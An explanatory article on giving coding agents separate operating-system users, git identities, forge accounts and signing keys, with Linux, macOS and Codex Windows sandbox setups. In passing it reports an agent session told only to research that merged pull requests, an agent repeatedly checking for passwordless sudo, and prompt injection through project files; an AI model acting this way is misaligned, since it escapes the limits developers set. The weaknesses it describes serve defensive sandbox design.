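# Separate operating-system users and bot identities for coding agents

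## Which of the developer's identities does a coding agent use?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. A developer starts it in a terminal and describes a task, and it works in the project folder until it finishes or needs input from the developer. Most projects use git, a version-control system that stores a project's history as a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the files with a message and names attached. Teams usually keep a copy of that history on a forge, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that hosts git repositories and reviews of changes.

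A coding agent can work under four separate identities. The operating system runs the agent's process as some user. Git records an author and a committer in every commit. The forge accepts a push from some account, and a commit may also carry a cryptographic signature made with somebody's key. On an ordinary laptop, all four identities are the developer's, so few people have had a reason to distinguish them. The distinction matters once a developer wants to separate the agent from herself. She can run it as its own operating-system user, or give it its own git name and forge account, but each measure changes only some of these identities.

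### From the prompt to the push

The language model acts on the laptop only through the program around it, called the harness. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *coding agent fundamentals*, describe the work as a loop. The model chooses a next step, the harness checks the step against its policy and calls a tool, and the operating system runs the tool, for instance the test command `pytest -q`, with ordinary permissions. The output, such as two failed tests and fourteen passed, goes back into the model's context, and the loop repeats.

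"Ordinary permissions" means the permissions of whoever started the harness. The Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains that a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs and keeps the same real user ID when it loads a different program. The user ID therefore passes from the developer's shell to the agent, then to `pytest`, then to the code under test. People tend to forget that last step. The blog post *Running Claude Code as yourself* points out that even a well-behaved agent may build an application that does damage when it runs, and the application has the developer's permissions too.

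An edit is a write to a file by one of these processes. A commit is normally a run of `git commit`, which stores the snapshot only on the laptop. Of these three steps, only `git push` contacts the forge and requires a credential check outside the laptop.

### Dana's four identities, changed one at a time

In a hypothetical example, Dana works on a Linux laptop as the user `dana`. Her git configuration contains her name and email address, turns on commit signing and specifies her signing key. Her project is on GitHub, and git can obtain a token for her account, which is a long random string used as a password. She starts a coding agent as `dana` and asks it to fix a failing invoice test. The agent runs the tests, edits `invoice.py`, commits the change and pushes it to GitHub.

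When the agent opens `invoice.py`, the operating system checks whether `dana` may do so. The same check would pass for her private keys or tax returns. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, a blog post on protecting password files, points out that the agent can reach any file the developer can, and that the request for permission beforehand comes from the agent's own software.

When the agent commits a change, git fills in the author (who wrote it) and the committer (who recorded it). Both are plain text that git does not verify. By default they come from the settings `user.name` and `user.email`, according to Git's configuration manual, and environment variables can override them. Git then signs the commit with the key named in Dana's configuration, and GitHub can check the signature against the public key she has registered there.

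The push needs a credential. According to Git's FAQ, the `user.name` setting, which supplies the name in the commit, has no effect on logging in to remote services. Over HTTPS, git gets a username and a token from a small program called a credential helper. Over SSH, a protocol for encrypted logins, it uses a key pair, and on most hosts one key pair identifies one user. GitHub accepts this push because the token belongs to Dana, who has write access to the repository. Nothing in the resulting record distinguishes the commit from one she made herself.

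Suppose Dana now creates a second user on the laptop, `agent`, and runs the agent as that user. She can close her private files to it with ordinary file permissions. Whether the agent still uses her other identities depends on what she gives it. A new user's home folder contains no git name, token or signing key, so the agent could not push without help. To make pushes work, Dana keeps her name and credential settings in the project's own git configuration, passes her token in an environment variable, and puts a copy of her signing key where `agent` can read it. The commit then looks exactly as it did before, and GitHub records a push by Dana. Some real setups leak credentials this way. The launch script in *Running Claude Code as yourself* copies the developer's whole environment to a separate user called `aicoder`, so the post warns readers not to keep API tokens in their shell environment.

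Suppose instead that the agent runs as `dana` again and only the name and email in its commits change. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt (2026) sets four environment variables when the agent commits, for the author's and committer's names and emails, and another when it pushes, to select a bot's SSH key. If Dana sets only the first four, `git log` shows `dana-bot` as both author and committer, but the agent still pushes with her token, signs with her key, and can read everything she can. GitHub's web pages can make the agent look more separate from Dana than it is. GitHub links a commit to a user by matching the commit's email address with one on an account, so a bot's address is enough to link the commit to the bot's profile. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, this link doesn't give the user access to the repository.

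The forge account can also change on its own. Dana registers a bot account, gives it write access to this one repository and has `git push` use the bot's SSH key, but leaves her own name and signing key unchanged. GitHub now accepts the push from the bot. Anyone who clones the repository still sees only Dana, because a commit has no field for the account that pushed it and pushing does not rewrite the commit. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, logs in with its own token, so a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of commits) that the agent opens with `gh` can still appear under Dana's account.

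Of the four, the pushing account is probably the easiest to misjudge, because the credential may come from software that people don't think of as part of the agent. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that ran continuously in a terminal session on a remote machine and received instructions over WhatsApp. It could sometimes reach repositories that its owner had never meant it to touch, because VS Code's credential helper gave it access while the owner's editor was connected. The owner had switched off SSH key forwarding, and the logs confirmed that no forwarded keys were present.

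The blog post *Sandboxing coding agents* recommends giving agents their own SSH key, used only for signing, and an author name that clearly isn't a person's. The developer adds the public key to her own GitHub account. If Dana adopts the key but not the name, the commit carries her name and a signature from the agent's key. Her own process still pushes the commit with her usual token, because the SSH key is only for signing. A reviewer can pick out the commit by looking up which key signed it, but not by checking only that the signature is valid.

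| What Dana changes | User running the process | Author and committer | Account that pushes | Key that signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `dana` | Dana | Dana | Dana's |
| Operating-system user | **`agent`** | Dana | Dana | Dana's |
| Commit text | `dana` | **dana-bot** | Dana | Dana's |
| Forge account | `dana` | Dana | **the bot** | Dana's |
| Signing key | `dana` | Dana | Dana | **the agent's** |

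### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

In computer security, a principal is the identity, human or machine, that a system checks when deciding whether to allow access. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as the entity that receives authorizations and is "thus the unit of accountability". Dana's user account on her laptop and her GitHub account are both principals, but the name `dana-bot` in a commit is not, because no system grants it any permissions.

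Ambient authority is power that a program has because of who started it, rather than because someone granted it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is Unix file permissions, where a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

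A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and that someone has tricked into misusing it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and it overwrote the billing records.

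A coding agent that runs as Dana fits both descriptions fairly well. She asked it to repair a test, but it can also use her private keys and every repository her token opens. It also reads text by people who have none of that access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists where such text enters: the project's README, the instruction file AGENTS.md that the agent loads automatically, prompt templates stored in the project, and comments in the source code. Any of these can steer the model towards an attacker's command, and a single unrestricted shell command can read secrets, contact the network or rewrite git history. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, which an engineer could inspect for the mistake, but the agent acts on a model's interpretation of text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats this as the common root of several attacks. It argues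 that better detection will reduce these attacks but not end them, so explicit constraints must set what an agent may do, whatever the model concludes.

### Limiting and recording

Developers separate an agent's identity from their own to limit what the agent can do, even when something has misled it, and to keep a record of what it did. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of vendors' documentation and terms of service, also makes this distinction by coding who may cause an event separately from who performed it and under which recorded identity.

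The operating-system user limits which files and processes on the laptop the agent can reach, but it leaves no trace in the commit. Author and committer text only records who made a change, and it is weak evidence because any process that can run git can write any name there. The forge account both limits and records, since its permissions restrict what the agent can do on the forge and the forge logs events under its name. A signing key also serves as a record, and it gives better evidence than the text if the agent cannot also sign with Dana's key. An agent running as `dana` can reach her key when it is unlocked, so the signature's value as a record depends on the operating system keeping the agent away from that key.

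Both purposes can fail at once when agents borrow a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, where Claude Code sessions worked through the engineers' own GitHub accounts. Manji associates 657 of the 786 merged pull requests with agents, but only 229 of these carried an explicit marker such as a co-author line. Manji inferred that the other 428 were agent work because they came from the technical lead's account. In the period for which session transcripts survive, they show that a session opened 330 of 342 such requests. Whether a marker was present depended on the workflow and was a poor guide to who had written the code. One session, instructed to do research and take no action, merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The account had permission to merge, so only the prompt restricted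 the session. This evidence comes from one small company and was reported by its own technical lead, but the mechanism would be the same wherever agents share a person's credentials.

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities but warns that this is not enough by itself. If Dana's bot account has all the permissions of her own account, the log shows more accurately who did what, but the separate account doesn't protect her. If the agent runs as a separate `agent` user with her token, her private files are safe from it, but GitHub credits her with everything it pushes.

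Even a well-chosen principal gives only coarse control over permissions. Miller and colleagues observe that creating a user account for a program does not give each running instance its own authority. If Dana runs two sessions as `agent`, one to fix the test and one to update the deployment scripts, each can do whatever the other can. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* calls for permissions based on the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not also get write access to the build pipeline. It also says that nobody has tested how well separation designs work in software repositories, where the documentation is full of real commands.

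## How is an agent run as its own user on Linux and macOS?

Unix administrators have long given programs their own users. A database server typically runs as the user `postgres` and a web server as `www-data`, so an attacker who takes over the web server cannot simply open the database's files. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app a unique user ID (UID), the number by which the kernel, the core of the operating system, identifies a user. Until Android 9, apps were separated from one another mainly by these UIDs. A coding agent can also run as its own user, but Dana wants the agent to edit some of her files, so she also needs a way to share them with it.

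### Creating the user and closing the home folder

Creating a user requires administrator rights, but only once. On Linux, Dana can run `sudo useradd -m -s /bin/bash agent`, which adds the user, creates a home folder and assigns a shell. On a Mac, she can add a standard user in System Settings. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* also gives terminal commands for the Mac, though one of them misspells the tool `dscl`. In this example, `dana` has UID 1000 and `agent` has UID 1001 on Dana's Linux laptop.

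Every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, which set read, write and execute access for the owner, the group and everyone else. The usual notation adds 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so mode `0600` lets the owner read and write and gives nobody else any access. On a folder, the execute bit means search permission, the right to reach something inside by name. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel requires search permission on every folder it passes through when following a path. If `/home/dana` has mode `0700`, `agent` cannot follow a path through it, even if the files and folders inside have looser permissions.

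A developer might give other users search-only permission on her home folder so that the agent can reach a project inside it. The agent then can't list the folder, but it can reach any other file there if it has the file's name and the file's own permissions are open. Android used to give apps' home folders the same kind of access, with mode 751, but later changed the default to 700 for newer apps.

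An access control list (ACL) adds entries for particular users and groups to the nine bits. Gruenbacher's *acl(5)* (2002) gives the order in which Linux goes through them:

1. If the process's user owns the file, the owner's permissions decide.
2. Otherwise, if an entry names that user, that entry decides, up to a limit called the mask.
3. Otherwise, if the process belongs to the file's group or to a group named in an entry, one matching entry must grant the access, again up to the mask.
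4. Otherwise, the permissions for everyone else decide.

The kernel stops at the first step that applies, so a file with mode `0604` is readable by users outside its group but not by the group's members. Dana could use this to shut out a group that contains the agent, but that is bad practice according to *acl(5)*, because some helper programs let a process drop its groups.

*Keeping secrets from Claude Code* sets a password file to `0600`, then mistakenly suggests `0640` "for extra certainty", to deny the agent's group explicitly. That change actually gives the file's group permission to read it. Many Linux systems give each user a private group, so the damage there is usually small. Mac users normally share the group `staff`, and an agent user created in System Settings would also belong to it, so the change could let the agent read the file.

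These checks don't restrict root, the superuser, who can read and write any file. The agent's user must therefore not be allowed to run `sudo`, the command that lets a permitted user act as root or as another user. An agent may well check whether it can use `sudo`. In *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, the developer behind joshtronic reports that his agent tried "on numerous occasions" to find out whether it had passwordless `sudo`.

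### Starting the agent without Dana's environment

Dana can use `sudo` to start the agent as the other user. A sudo rule that lets `dana` run commands as `agent` without a password is reasonably safe, because it doesn't let `agent` run commands as `dana`. How she starts the agent determines what it inherits from her session. According to *sudo(8)*, `sudo -u agent -i` starts a login shell for `agent` with an environment similar to that of a fresh login, reads that user's startup files and tries to change to its home folder. The `-E` option instead asks `sudo` to keep Dana's environment variables, which may include her tokens. The `aicoder` launch script has the same effect as `-E`.

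By default, `sudo` gives the new process the target user's groups, but `-P` keeps the caller's. If Dana belongs to a group that can administer the machine and starts an agent with `-P`, the agent belongs to that group as well.

A child process inherits its parent's working folder, and the kernel looks up relative paths from there, so an agent may be able to read files inside a home folder that it has no permission to search. Suppose Dana has closed her home folder to other users, and she runs `sudo -u agent claude` in `/home/dana/projects/invoices`, which has the common mode `0755`. The agent can't open `invoice.py` by its full path, because that lookup needs search permission on `/home/dana`. The relative path `invoice.py` works because the lookup starts below that folder. `../payroll/notes.txt` also works if the neighbouring project has ordinary permissions. The agent still can't reach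 `/home/dana/.aws`, which also requires search permission on `/home/dana`. Adding sudo's `-i` option avoids the problem by moving the process to the agent's own home folder first.

### Signals, memory and environment variables

An agent that runs as `dana` can stop many of her running programs by sending them signals, and can read their memory with a debugger. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes how an attacker who controls one of a user's programs can attach to her SSH sessions or her GPG agent, which holds signing keys, and extract credentials from memory. Yama is an optional kernel module that by default lets a process attach only to its own descendants. Some programs, including `ssh-agent`, also block other processes from attaching to them.

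Even with Yama's default setting, an agent running as `dana` can usually read a token from the environment of another of her programs. Linux shows a process's initial environment variables in `/proc/<pid>/environ`. *ptrace(2)* classes reading that file as a less dangerous operation than attaching a debugger, and Yama restricts only attaching.

Giving the agent its own UID stops it from reading the environment of Dana's processes, attaching to them or sending them signals. To read a process's environment or attach to it, the caller's user and group IDs must all match the target's, unless the caller has a special privilege. To send a signal, the sender's real or effective user ID must equal the target's real or saved user ID, according to *kill(2)*, with a similar exception for privileged processes. The signal rule also applies to Dana, who can press Ctrl-C in the terminal where the agent runs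 but has to type `sudo -u agent kill` and the process number to stop a runaway test server from another window.

Processes under the same UID get no such protection from each other, so two agents that should not see each other's tokens need separate users.

### One credentials file and one project folder

The commands below set up Dana's laptop. Her cloud credentials stay in her home folder, and the invoice project moves out of it to `/srv`. Both users join a new group called `invoices`. Dana has to log in again before the new group applies to her own session.

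```
sudo useradd -m -s /bin/bash agent
sudo groupadd invoices
sudo usermod -aG invoices dana
sudo usermod -aG invoices agent

chmod 700 /home/dana
chmod 600 /home/dana/.aws/credentials

sudo mv /home/dana/invoices /srv/invoices
sudo chgrp -R invoices /srv/invoices
sudo chmod -R u+rwX,g+rwX,o= /srv/invoices
chmod 600 /srv/invoices/.env
```

She then starts a shell with `sudo -u agent -i` and tries a few commands. Process 4242 is one of her own shells.

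| Command run as `agent` | The check that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `cat /home/dana/.aws/credentials` | UID 1001 neither owns `/home/dana` nor belongs to its group, and everyone else lacks search permission | Permission denied |
| `cat /srv/invoices/invoice.py` | The group `invoices` may search the folder and read the file | Prints the file |
| `touch /srv/invoices/test_new.py` | The group may write to the folder | Creates the file |
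| `cat /srv/invoices/.env` | The group matches but has no permissions on the file | Permission denied |
| `rm -f /srv/invoices/.env` | The group may write to the folder | Deletes the file |
| `kill 4242` | The user IDs differ | Operation not permitted |
| `cat /proc/4242/environ` | The user IDs differ | Permission denied |

The kernel denies access to the credentials file at the closed home folder, before checking the file's own mode, so the folder would have protected the file even if Dana had forgotten the `chmod 600`.

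Deleting a file with `rm` changes the folder that lists it, so the kernel checks the folder's permissions rather than the file's. `agent` cannot read Dana's `.env`, but it can delete the file and put another in its place. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* recommends `chmod 600` for password files inside the project, which keeps their contents secret but does not prevent the agent from deleting or replacing them. Dana would do better to keep such files out of any folder the agent can write to.

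### Separate clones or one shared folder

The simplest way for Dana and the agent to share code is for each to keep a clone, a full copy of the repository, in their own home folder and exchange commits through git. A clone contains only what git tracks, so a password file that the project tells git to ignore stays only in Dana's copy. Dana doesn't have to think further about permissions, and both can work at once without overwriting each other's files. But neither sees the other's unfinished edits, and Dana has to fetch the agent's commits before she can run them in her own copy.

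It is more secure for the developer to fetch the agent's commits herself, because the agent then needs no access to her account. SandVault, a Mac tool that runs agents in a limited user account, works this way. According to GitPedia's *Sandvault* (2025), a copy of the project's README, the tool clones her repository into the agent's home folder and adds the clone to her original repository as a remote (a named link to another copy). She then runs `git fetch sandvault` to collect the agent's commits.

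Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) links the copies in the opposite direction. Many of the agent's repositories have a remote such as `ssh://paul@localhost/~/src/example`, which connects to the developer's account over SSH on the same machine. Anyone who can log in this way can act as the developer, so the agent must never hold a key or password for that account. The fetch-only direction therefore seems the better default.

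Other developers want to see each edit as the agent makes it, so they need a shared workspace, a project folder that both users can write to. Both users can write to the folder in Dana's example, but permissions become a problem with the first file that `agent` creates there. By default, `test_new.py` belongs to `agent` and to that user's primary group. With a common default it gets mode `0644`, so Dana can read the file but cannot edit it.

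Dana runs `sudo chmod 2770 /srv/invoices`, where the leading 2 sets the setgid bit. New files in the folder then take the group `invoices`, whoever creates them. New subfolders inherit the bit, but Dana has to set it separately on existing ones. `test_new.py` would now belong to the right group, but its mode would still be `0644`, which gives the group no write permission.

Dana could next change the umask, a setting of each process that removes permissions from the files it creates. Novell's *Handling ACLs* gives the example of a umask of `027`, which removes write permission from the group and all permissions from everyone else. The common value `022` removes the group's write permission, while `002` keeps it. The setting has to apply to every program that either user runs, including those started by an editor or a background service. A single missed program can create files that the other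 user cannot edit.

A default ACL attaches the rule to the folder instead. With `sudo setfacl -m d:g:invoices:rwx /srv/invoices`, Dana sets the starting permissions for new files there, and Linux doesn't apply the umask to them. New subfolders inherit the default, but she still has to apply it to existing ones.

A default ACL does not cover every file. A program that creates a file requests a mode, and according to *acl(5)*, Linux removes any permission the request did not include. If a tool requests `0600`, as many do for temporary files, the mask is empty and the group gets no access, whatever the default ACL specifies. If it requests `0644`, the group can read but not write. Moving a file into the folder does not apply the default ACL either, because `mv` keeps the file's existing permissions. On a file with an ACL, changing the group digit with `chmod` changes the mask, which limits the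 permissions of all named users and groups.

A developer who tried a shared group with umask `002` on a Mac reported that the file-writing tool in Claude Code 2.0.69 did not follow the umask, so he could not reliably edit the files it wrote. He switched to macOS ACLs, which have no mask. He gave the project folder one entry for the agent's user and one for himself, with flags that make new files and subfolders inherit both. He needs his own entry because the agent owns the files it creates. His script also grants the agent search permission on the folders above the project, which is a reason to keep projects outside the home folder where possible.

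A shared workspace can fail in more ways than two clones. Git's ownership check can also block commands in a repository that belongs to another user. For most projects, clones are probably worth the extra fetch.

### Two Linux setups

The Debian 13 setup that Illuminated Computing published in June 2026 runs the agent as its own user. The developer's account holds cloud credentials, SSH keys and password files from dozens of customers, so its home folder has mode `0700`. The agent's user has similar configuration files without secrets. To give the agent a task, the developer opens a terminal tab, switches to the agent's user with `su` and starts a session in tmux, a program that keeps several terminal windows in one. A yellow status bar marks the agent's sessions. Claude Code runs there with its permission prompts off, but it has to ask for anything that needs `sudo`.

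The agent also has its own Postgres users and databases for development and testing. None of these users has superuser rights. The database server runs under a third operating-system user, and a Postgres superuser can make the server run programs as that user. An agent with superuser rights could therefore reach files that its own UID cannot open.

The agent is less separate from the developer on GitHub. It has its own SSH key, but the developer added the key to his own GitHub profile, so GitHub treats pushes made with it as his. The key is protected by a password, and the developer does the pushing and pulling himself. However, he does this in a shell that runs as the agent's user, and he mentions that the agent could install a program to record his typing. Fetching the commits into his own operating-system account and pushing from there would keep the password out of the agent's reach.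 He has used the setup for months and likes it, which is better evidence that it is comfortable to use than that it resists attack.

The command-line tool agent-as-unix-user automates much of this on Linux. Its PyPI page, *A⁴U²*, shows every command it runs. `au new` creates a user and a group, adds the developer to the group, and gives the agent's home folder mode `2770` and a default ACL. This lets the developer work in the agent's home folder, while the agent cannot enter hers. She can share an existing project with `au mount add --rw ~/example`, or share it without write access.

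The tool starts the agent through a small setuid program, which runs with its owner's UID instead of the caller's. Root owns the program, and only members of the agent's group may run it. The program clears all environment variables except `LANG` and `TERM`, drops the developer's groups and then switches to the agent's user. The developer can pass other variables with `--env`. Because the program is in the agent's home folder, the agent could replace it with another program, which the developer would then run as herself. The tool therefore compares the program's fingerprint with a stored value before each run.

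Other parts of Linux can also identify the agent by its UID. The tool's PyPI page includes a recipe for sending the agent's web traffic through a filtering proxy, using firewall rules that apply only to that user. The tool doesn't set up this filter itself.

*Keeping secrets from Claude Code* now prefers bubblewrap to a separate user, calling it faster and more flexible. Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. joshtronic, by contrast, has moved to running agents mainly under a separate user with mostly read-only grants. An unexpected benefit was that his shell aliases no longer confuse the agents.

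### SandVault and the Mac

SandVault combines a separate user with sandbox-exec, a macOS tool that applies extra restrictions to a program. Its creator writes on the project page (Code of Honor, *sandvault*) that he had tried Docker containers and virtual machines and wanted something lighter. McQuaid (2026), a maintainer of the Mac package manager Homebrew, called it his favourite sandbox so far because it needs no Docker.

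SandVault runs the agent of a Mac user named `dana` as a separate user, `sandvault-dana`. The agent can write to its own home folder and to the shared workspace `/Users/Shared/sv-dana`, and it can read system folders such as `/usr` and `/bin`. It cannot access other users' home folders. SandVault normally switches users much as `sudo -u` does, but it can also connect over SSH.

According to GitPedia's copy of the SandVault README, running the agent as a separate user protects the developer's home folder even with sandbox-exec turned off. The agent can still reach removable drives, though, and write to files elsewhere that any user may write to. Sandbox-exec prevents both, but it causes a problem for Mac and iPhone developers. Apple's `swift` build tool starts its own sandbox, and macOS does not allow one sandbox inside another, so they have to turn off Swift's sandbox or run that session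 without SandVault's.

macOS also keeps each user's passwords and keys in a separate login keychain, an encrypted store in the user's Library folder. A new user for the agent therefore starts without Dana's saved passwords. The agent's own keychain may not work until somebody has logged in to the Mac's desktop as that user once, because a terminal session skips the step that normally creates and unlocks it. SandVault users sometimes see a keychain dialog for another reason: files copied into the shared workspace can arrive without the right ACLs, and a rebuild command repairs them.

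Privacy permissions on macOS are only partly separate for each user. macOS stores consent for contacts, calendars and photos per user, so Dana's answers to prompts such as "Terminal would like to access your contacts" do not carry over to `agent`. Full Disk Access, which lets an app access many privacy-protected files, applies to the whole Mac. It does not override ordinary file permissions, so a user still cannot open another user's home folder if its permissions block other users.

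The desktop belongs to whoever is logged in, so a program running as the agent's user cannot open a window on Dana's screen, and SandVault's developer has found no way around this. For web testing, SandVault starts a browser without a window on Dana's side and lets the agent control it over a local connection. For iPhone apps, it runs Apple's simulator on her side too, passes on only a fixed list of commands, and refuses to install any app from outside `/Users/Shared`. The browser and simulator presumably run with Dana's permissions, so the agent's separate user account no longer limits what it can do through them, and the connections have to limit its requests instead.

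## How are agents run under separate accounts on Windows?

On Windows, OpenAI's coding agent Codex creates two extra users during setup and runs the model's commands under them, whereas a Linux developer has to create a separate user for her agent or install a tool that does. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that he first tried to restrict Codex under the developer's own account, but changed course because he could not reliably cut off its network access that way. Wiesen is an engineer at OpenAI, which published his piece on 13 May 2026, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026).

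When Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, meaning no environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can do. Developers on Windows could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let Codex run everything unchecked. Wiesen wanted them to have Codex's normal default, in which commands can read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder, and use the internet only if the developer allows it. Because broad read access was a requirement from the start, the Codex user accounts can see far more of the developer's files than the `agent` user in the Linux example.

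### Three Windows features that did not fit

Windows has no ready-made equivalent of bubblewrap, which Codex uses on Linux. Wiesen considered three built-in features before he designed his own sandbox.

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox for apps, enforces a real boundary, but it suits apps whose developers know in advance exactly what the app needs to access. Developers can't know this for a coding agent, which may run shells, git, Python, package managers, build tools and any other program the model calls.

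Windows Sandbox is a lightweight virtual machine that opens a fresh Windows desktop and discards everything in it when the session ends. It is a stronger barrier than AppContainer and runs far more kinds of software. But the developer's project, tools and settings are outside it, so Codex would have had to set up each new desktop and pass files in and out. Home editions of Windows don't include it.

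Integrity levels looked more promising. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher label than its own, even if the file's ACL permits it. Codex could have run its commands at low integrity and relabelled the project folder as low, without administrator rights. But the folder's new label would apply to every program on the machine, so it would no longer stop other low-integrity processes, which are the least trusted, from changing the developer's source code.

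### A second check on every write

Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier (SID), much as Unix uses numeric IDs. Every process carries an access token, which holds the SIDs of its user and groups and any special privileges. Each entry in a file's access control list (ACL) allows or denies access for a particular SID, and Windows checks these entries against the token when a process opens the file.

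Windows assigns SIDs to user accounts, groups and individual login sessions. The local administrators' group, for example, has the SID `S-1-5-32-544`. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no user or group and add it to ACLs. Wiesen calls this a synthetic SID, and his prototype used one named `sandbox-write`.

The prototype combined this SID with a restricted token, a process identity with an added list of SIDs that must also pass the access check. Wiesen chose the write-restricted kind, for which Windows makes the extra check only when a process tries to write. A write succeeds only if both of these conditions hold:

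1. The file's ACL allows the token's normal user to write.
2. The ACL also allows at least one SID in the token's restricted list to write.

Codex put three SIDs in the list: `sandbox-write`, the SID of the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group. It gave `sandbox-write` permission to write, execute and delete in the project folder and in any other folders the developer named in her configuration. It then denied the same SID write access to the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders.

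Suppose Dana has a Windows laptop and starts this prototype in `C:\Users\dana\invoices`. The two conditions give these results:

| File a command tries to change | Does the ACL allow Dana? | Does it allow a SID in the restricted list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` in the project | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Changes the file |
| `.git\config` in the project | Yes | No, Codex denied `sandbox-write` | Access denied |
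| `C:\Users\dana\Documents\taxes.xlsx` | Yes | No | Access denied |
| `C:\Windows\win.ini` | No | No | Access denied |
| A file in a folder where Everyone may write | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Changes the file |

The weakness in the last row remains in the current version. Codex sometimes warns that the Everyone group can write to certain folders, and the *Windows* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation explains that the sandbox cannot fully protect them. If nothing else on the machine depends on that permission, Dana has to remove it herself.

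The rule for `.git` matters for the commit record. That folder can contain hooks, scripts that git runs automatically, so a command with write access could plant one to run later as Dana, outside the sandbox. But `git commit` also writes to `.git`, so it should fail inside the sandbox. If Dana then approves running it outside, the commit runs under her own user.

Reading needs only the normal check. The prototype's token still belonged to Dana, so its commands could read everything she could.

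### Why blocking the network required another user

Adding a rule to Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, which Wiesen at first wanted to avoid asking for. Instead, Codex set environment variables that made common tools fail. `HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:9` sends web traffic to a dead address on the laptop, and `GIT_SSH_COMMAND=cmd /c exit 1` replaces git's SSH command with one that fails immediately. Codex also put a folder of dummy `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real programs in the search path. If a `git push` or a package installation failed for this reason, the developer could approve it.

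However, programs can ignore environment variables. A short Python script that opened its own network connection would have bypassed them, whether or not an attacker had written it. Wiesen considered this protection too weak and accepted a setup step that requires administrator rights.

Even with those rights, he could not write a suitable firewall rule for the prototype:

- A rule for a user would have matched Dana, because the commands ran as her, and so would have cut off her browser as well.
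- A rule for `codex.exe` would not have covered the git and Python processes that it starts, while a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked Python programs that had nothing to do with Codex.
- A rule for a port or address would have been the wrong restriction. Wiesen wanted to block all outbound traffic from the agent's commands, and had no wish to close port 443, which secure websites use, to everything else.

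The `sandbox-write` SID marked exactly the right processes, but Windows cannot match a firewall rule against a token's restricted list. It matches only the token's principal, which was still Dana. A synthetic SID can therefore identify a process in file permissions but not in firewall rules. To block network access for the agent's commands alone, Codex had to run them as a different user.

### How the current version starts a command

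The current sandbox has two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. Commands that may use the network run as `CodexSandboxOnline`, which those rules do not cover. Commands still run with a write-restricted token that lists the same kinds of SID as before. Because the token now belongs to a sandbox user, a write succeeds only if the ACL allows both that user and one of the listed SIDs.

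A separate program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, makes the changes that need an administrator's approval, so `codex.exe` never has to run with administrator rights. The setup program creates the synthetic SID and the two users if they don't already exist. It encrypts and stores the users' login details, then creates the firewall rules or checks that the existing ones are correct.

Codex needs those login details later to log in as a sandbox user and start a command. It encrypts them with the Data Protection API, a Windows service for storing secrets, and keeps them where the sandbox users cannot read them. This restriction is essential because the encryption is machine-wide, according to a January 2026 entry in the Codex change log, copied in *Commit graph*. Any user on the laptop who can read the encrypted file can also decrypt it. If a command running as `CodexSandboxOffline` could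 read the stored passwords, it might be able to log in as `CodexSandboxOnline` and get around the firewall.

Starting the command turned out to be harder than creating the users. Wiesen first expected `codex.exe` to log in as the sandbox user, build the restricted token and launch the command with it. The first two steps worked, but the third ran into a limit on Windows privileges: a process running as Dana could not reliably launch a program with another user's restricted token. He added a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, to do the last part from the other side of the login boundary. If Dana asks Codex to run her tests, the sequence is as follows:

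1. `codex.exe`, running as Dana, calls the Windows function `CreateProcessWithLogonW` to start the command runner as the sandbox user. The runner's token is not yet restricted.
2. The runner opens its own token, which already belongs to the sandbox user, and reads the SID of its login session.
3. It calls `CreateRestrictedToken` to build a token with the restricted list.
4. It calls `CreateProcessAsUserW` to start `pytest` with the new token. Any program that `pytest` starts is under the same restrictions.

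Here the harness runs under Dana's own account and only the commands run as a separate user, whereas in the Linux setups the whole agent does. A flaw in `codex.exe` would therefore expose everything Dana can reach. The sandbox also doesn't cover all of the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that app connectors, browser tools and MCP servers (programs that give a model extra tools) have their own controls.

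### What the sandbox users can read

By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder. Dana's is `C:\Users\dana`, which contains her documents, her settings and, in this example, her project. Running the agent's commands as a new user would have kept them away from her private files with no further setup.

Codex's setup gives up most of that protection so that commands can read what Dana can read. It grants the sandbox users read access to her profile folder and, where they lack it, to common system folders such as `C:\Windows` and `C:\Program Files`. Changing permissions on so many files can be slow, so Codex does it in the background.

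The separate account therefore limits writing and network use more than reading. A command running as `CodexSandboxOffline` can open the tax return in Dana's Documents folder, but it can't change the file or upload it to a website. If the command prints the tax return, however, the harness can send the text to OpenAI, because the model runs in the cloud and needs the output of its commands. A command running as `CodexSandboxOnline` could send the file anywhere.

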